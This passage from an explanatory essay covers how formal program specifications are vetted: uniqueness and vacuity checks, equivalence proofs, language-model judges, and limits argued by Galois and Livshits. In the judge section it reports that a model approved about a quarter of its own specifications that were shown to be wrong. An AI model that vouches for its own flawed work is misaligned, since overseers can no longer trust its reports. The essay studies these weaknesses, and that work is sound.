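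*ATLAS* (2025) automates the uniqueness check by assuming a different output and trying to derive a contradiction. Because the contradiction can be hard to prove, it also tries particular wrong outputs. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) reports ambiguous reference specifications in an older benchmark, including one that did not fix the length of the output array. Ambiguity isn't always a fault, though, since some tasks have several right answers.

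A failed proof attempt is hard to interpret unless it produces a counterexample. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes a first attempt to vet specifications by proving that known correct programs satisfy them. The proofs were hard to automate and often failed even when the specification was right, so a failure did not show whether the specification or the prover was at fault.

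### Repairing the specification and checking for vacuity

The natural repair is to add a second requirement:

S₂: the result is at least as large as every entry, and it is one of the entries

The uniqueness proof now works. If r and r′ both satisfy S₂, then r ≥ r′ because r′ is an entry, and r′ ≥ r because r is an entry, so they are equal.

But S₂ has the same kind of fault as some of the CLEVER references, since no program can satisfy it for an empty list, which has no entries. The uniqueness proof doesn't reveal this, because there can't be two different acceptable results where there are none. S₁ did not have this problem, since any number is at least as large as every entry of an empty list. To find the fault, one has to ask whether each permitted input has at least one acceptable output. A precondition solves it:

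S₃: if the list is not empty, the result is at least as large as every entry, and it is one of the entries

Preconditions also need checking, because they can exclude every input. Houdini, one of the older tools in the study by Misu and colleagues, generates many candidate conditions from templates and removes those that the verifier refutes. The verifier assumes preconditions are true and never refutes them, so contradictory ones accumulate. It accepted Houdini's specifications for 94% of the tasks in one benchmark, compared with 68% for the best method based on a language model. But in about 91% of Houdini's accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input tested. Using a solver to check whether any input satisfies the precondition would expose contradictions.

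A single requirement can also be vacuous. The rule "every request eventually gets an answer" holds in a system that never receives a request. *VerusEval* (2026) cites an efficient method for detecting such cases, which Ilan Beer and three colleagues published in 2001. None of these checks would have helped with S₁, because a correct program satisfies it on every list.

### Comparing independently written specifications

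Another specification for the same task is "sort the list and take the last entry". This one can run on a computer, and it provably agrees with S₃ on every non-empty list. The same comparison with S₁ would fail because S₁ also accepts other results.

*VERINA* (2025) distinguishes two directions of this comparison. A specification is sound relative to a reference if every program it accepts also satisfies the reference, and complete if it accepts every program that satisfies the reference. Relative to S₃, S₁ is complete but not sound. The result depends on the reference being right, and the errors in CLEVER show that this can't be assumed.

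*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to 3,037 programming problems in Lean. For each one, AI models wrote a postcondition, which states what must be true of the program's output. Lean could make about a third of these executable automatically. For the rest, a model wrote a second, executable version. The results had already passed a set of tests and been approved by language-model judges when attempts to prove that the two versions agree exposed errors in 31 problems. In 19 of these, the error was in the original version, which the tests had never run.

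Experts who reviewed 300 of the problems found errors in 21 (7%), compared with 1% for the proofs, although the reviewers also examined other parts, such as the programs. In nine cases, both versions of the postcondition contained the same misunderstanding of the problem, so the proof that they agree was correct but could not reveal the error. This is not surprising, since the executable version was a reformulation of the other, not a fresh reading of the problem. The reviewers missed an error that the researchers found only when they tried to prove the programs correct.

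Some evaluations measure only how similar two specifications look. One measure that Nair and colleagues used counts the names and operators that two texts share but ignores numbers and the symbols ≤, ≥ and ≠. Replacing "≥ every entry" with "≤ every entry" would not change the score.

In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) vetted requirements written in ordinary language by comparing programs instead of formulas. They had a language model write a specification from the record of a programming session at Meta. A second AI agent, which had seen neither the session nor the resulting code, rebuilt the program from that specification. Differences between the two programs pointed to missing requirements. In one project, the developer's summary did not say that failing to read a record and failing to delete one need different codes, and the agent that worked from it used one code for both.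 Over 72 projects, the rebuilt programs scored an average of 5.06 out of 6, and 5.74 after the researchers refined the specifications. However, the method can turn a bug in the original program into a requirement, and it can miss a gap in the specification if both agents fill it with the same guess.

### A language model as judge

A model can read a specification and the request behind it in seconds. It would probably spot the fault in S₁, but subtler errors are harder to spot. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge its own specifications, including 191 that had failed at least one example. It approved 49 of those 191 (about 26%), although running each one on the right example was enough to show that it was wrong.

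The judge did find the other 142 without being given any examples of hacks, which is useful for tasks that have no collection of them. But these figures don't count any correct specifications it may have rejected. A model that misread the request while writing a specification may misread it the same way while judging, so a different model might have done better. Judges had also missed the 31 errors that the equivalence proofs exposed in the work of Wang and colleagues.

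### Why vetting gives evidence and not proof

Vetting compares a formal specification with what people want, which is informal. Some of the methods above produce a proof, but the proof relates two formal texts, or a formal text and a program, and does not show that either matches what people want. Writing down what people want in formal terms would only produce another specification, which would also need vetting.

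Once a person confirms that 7 is the wrong answer for (3, 1, 3), we know that S₁ is wrong, however many other checks it passes. But a specification that passes every check may still have a fault that nobody looked for. S₃ has one in any language that lets a program change the list it receives. A program could overwrite every entry with zero and return zero, which satisfies S₃ if "entry" refers to the list as it is after the run. Examples that record only the original list and the result don't show whether the program changed the list, and Misu and colleagues say that their method doesn't cover such side effects. Mutation testing can find a fault of this kind if it happens to try the right change. In Ji's introductory example, a program adds one to each entry of a list, and an altered version that also deletes the last entry still satisfies the specification.

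Passing several checks is stronger evidence for a specification if the checks are likely to fail in different ways. Tests from human competitors, a proof of uniqueness and an expert's reading have little in common. If the same model produces two specifications and a verdict, all three may share one misreading.

### Systems without a usable specification

Vetting also assumes that people have decided what they want. *Specifications Don't Exist*, by Galois, a company that verifies systems for clients, argues that for most software they haven't. Galois says that a verified version of the widely used compiler GCC would be very expensive, but people know how to build one. A web browser is more difficult because nobody can say precisely what there would be to verify. When Galois asks clients whether a specification should allow some behaviour, they often reply that they have never thought about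 that situation.

Its main example is PDF, which has a well-maintained standard and many implementations. Many real files break the standard. Users blame the program if a file won't open, so programs repair the mistakes, each in its own way. In one large collection, Galois could not classify most files as either good or bad. After Galois had worked on a US defence research project for several years, its formal specification of PDF did not describe what existing programs do or settle what they should do.

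This is a strong argument against complete specifications for such systems, but a weaker one against partial ones. Nobody can say exactly what a PDF reader should display for a damaged file, yet hardly anyone would object to a proof that no file can make the program write outside its own memory. Such a proof would not show that the page looks right. Galois itself cites the Rust compiler's check against memory errors as a simple specification that covers a great many programs.

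In Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum*, the computer scientist Benjamin Livshits argues that programmers have always worked with incomplete specifications, for instance when they use a library after reading a short description of it. AI has reversed the roles, and the machine now guesses what the person wants. He thinks formal verification doesn't remove the guesswork, because a full specification of a real application is often longer and harder to write than the application.

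He recommends, among other things, testing general properties on random inputs. His example test for a sorting program checks only that the output is in order, so a program that always returns an empty list would pass. That program would fail the two ordinary tests he gives just before it, each of which has a fixed list and the expected answer.

### When a specification is easier to check than the code

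The usual reply to such doubts is that a short specification is easier to inspect than the code. Nobody could have read Alpöge's 17 million lines, but the statement they prove is one line long. For this reason, Paltenghi and Chandra want people to review specifications instead of AI-written code. Their specifications were on average 5.6 times shorter than the code changes they described.

This reply is right only if the specification is much shorter, counting any unvetted definitions it relies on. The Riemann Hypothesis meets this condition because experts had already examined Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Diem's specification has five lines for every seven lines of code, so reading it takes nearly as long as reading the program, and fewer people know the notation. If Livshits is right about ordinary applications, the reply is wrong for most of them, at least when the specification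 is meant to be complete.

The code also has to meet the specification. A proof shows that it does, under the proof's assumptions. Paltenghi and Chandra's specifications are in English and come without a proof, so a reviewer who reads only the specification relies on tests and language models to check the code against it. Paltenghi and Chandra have not yet studied how well such reviews work in practice.

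According to Galois, a useful specification is mathematically simple and easy to reason about. It describes what happens at a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings, and designers and users agree on it. It also stays much the same when the system changes, so people don't have to vet it again after every update. Specifications for compilers, cryptographic libraries and operating system kernels have these traits, and formal verification has had its main successes in these areas.

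Even then, readers have to look for what is missing. S₁ is a single line that anyone can understand, and it is true of the largest number in a list. Its shortness still helps, because a reader can keep all of it in mind while trying to think of a bad program that satisfies it.
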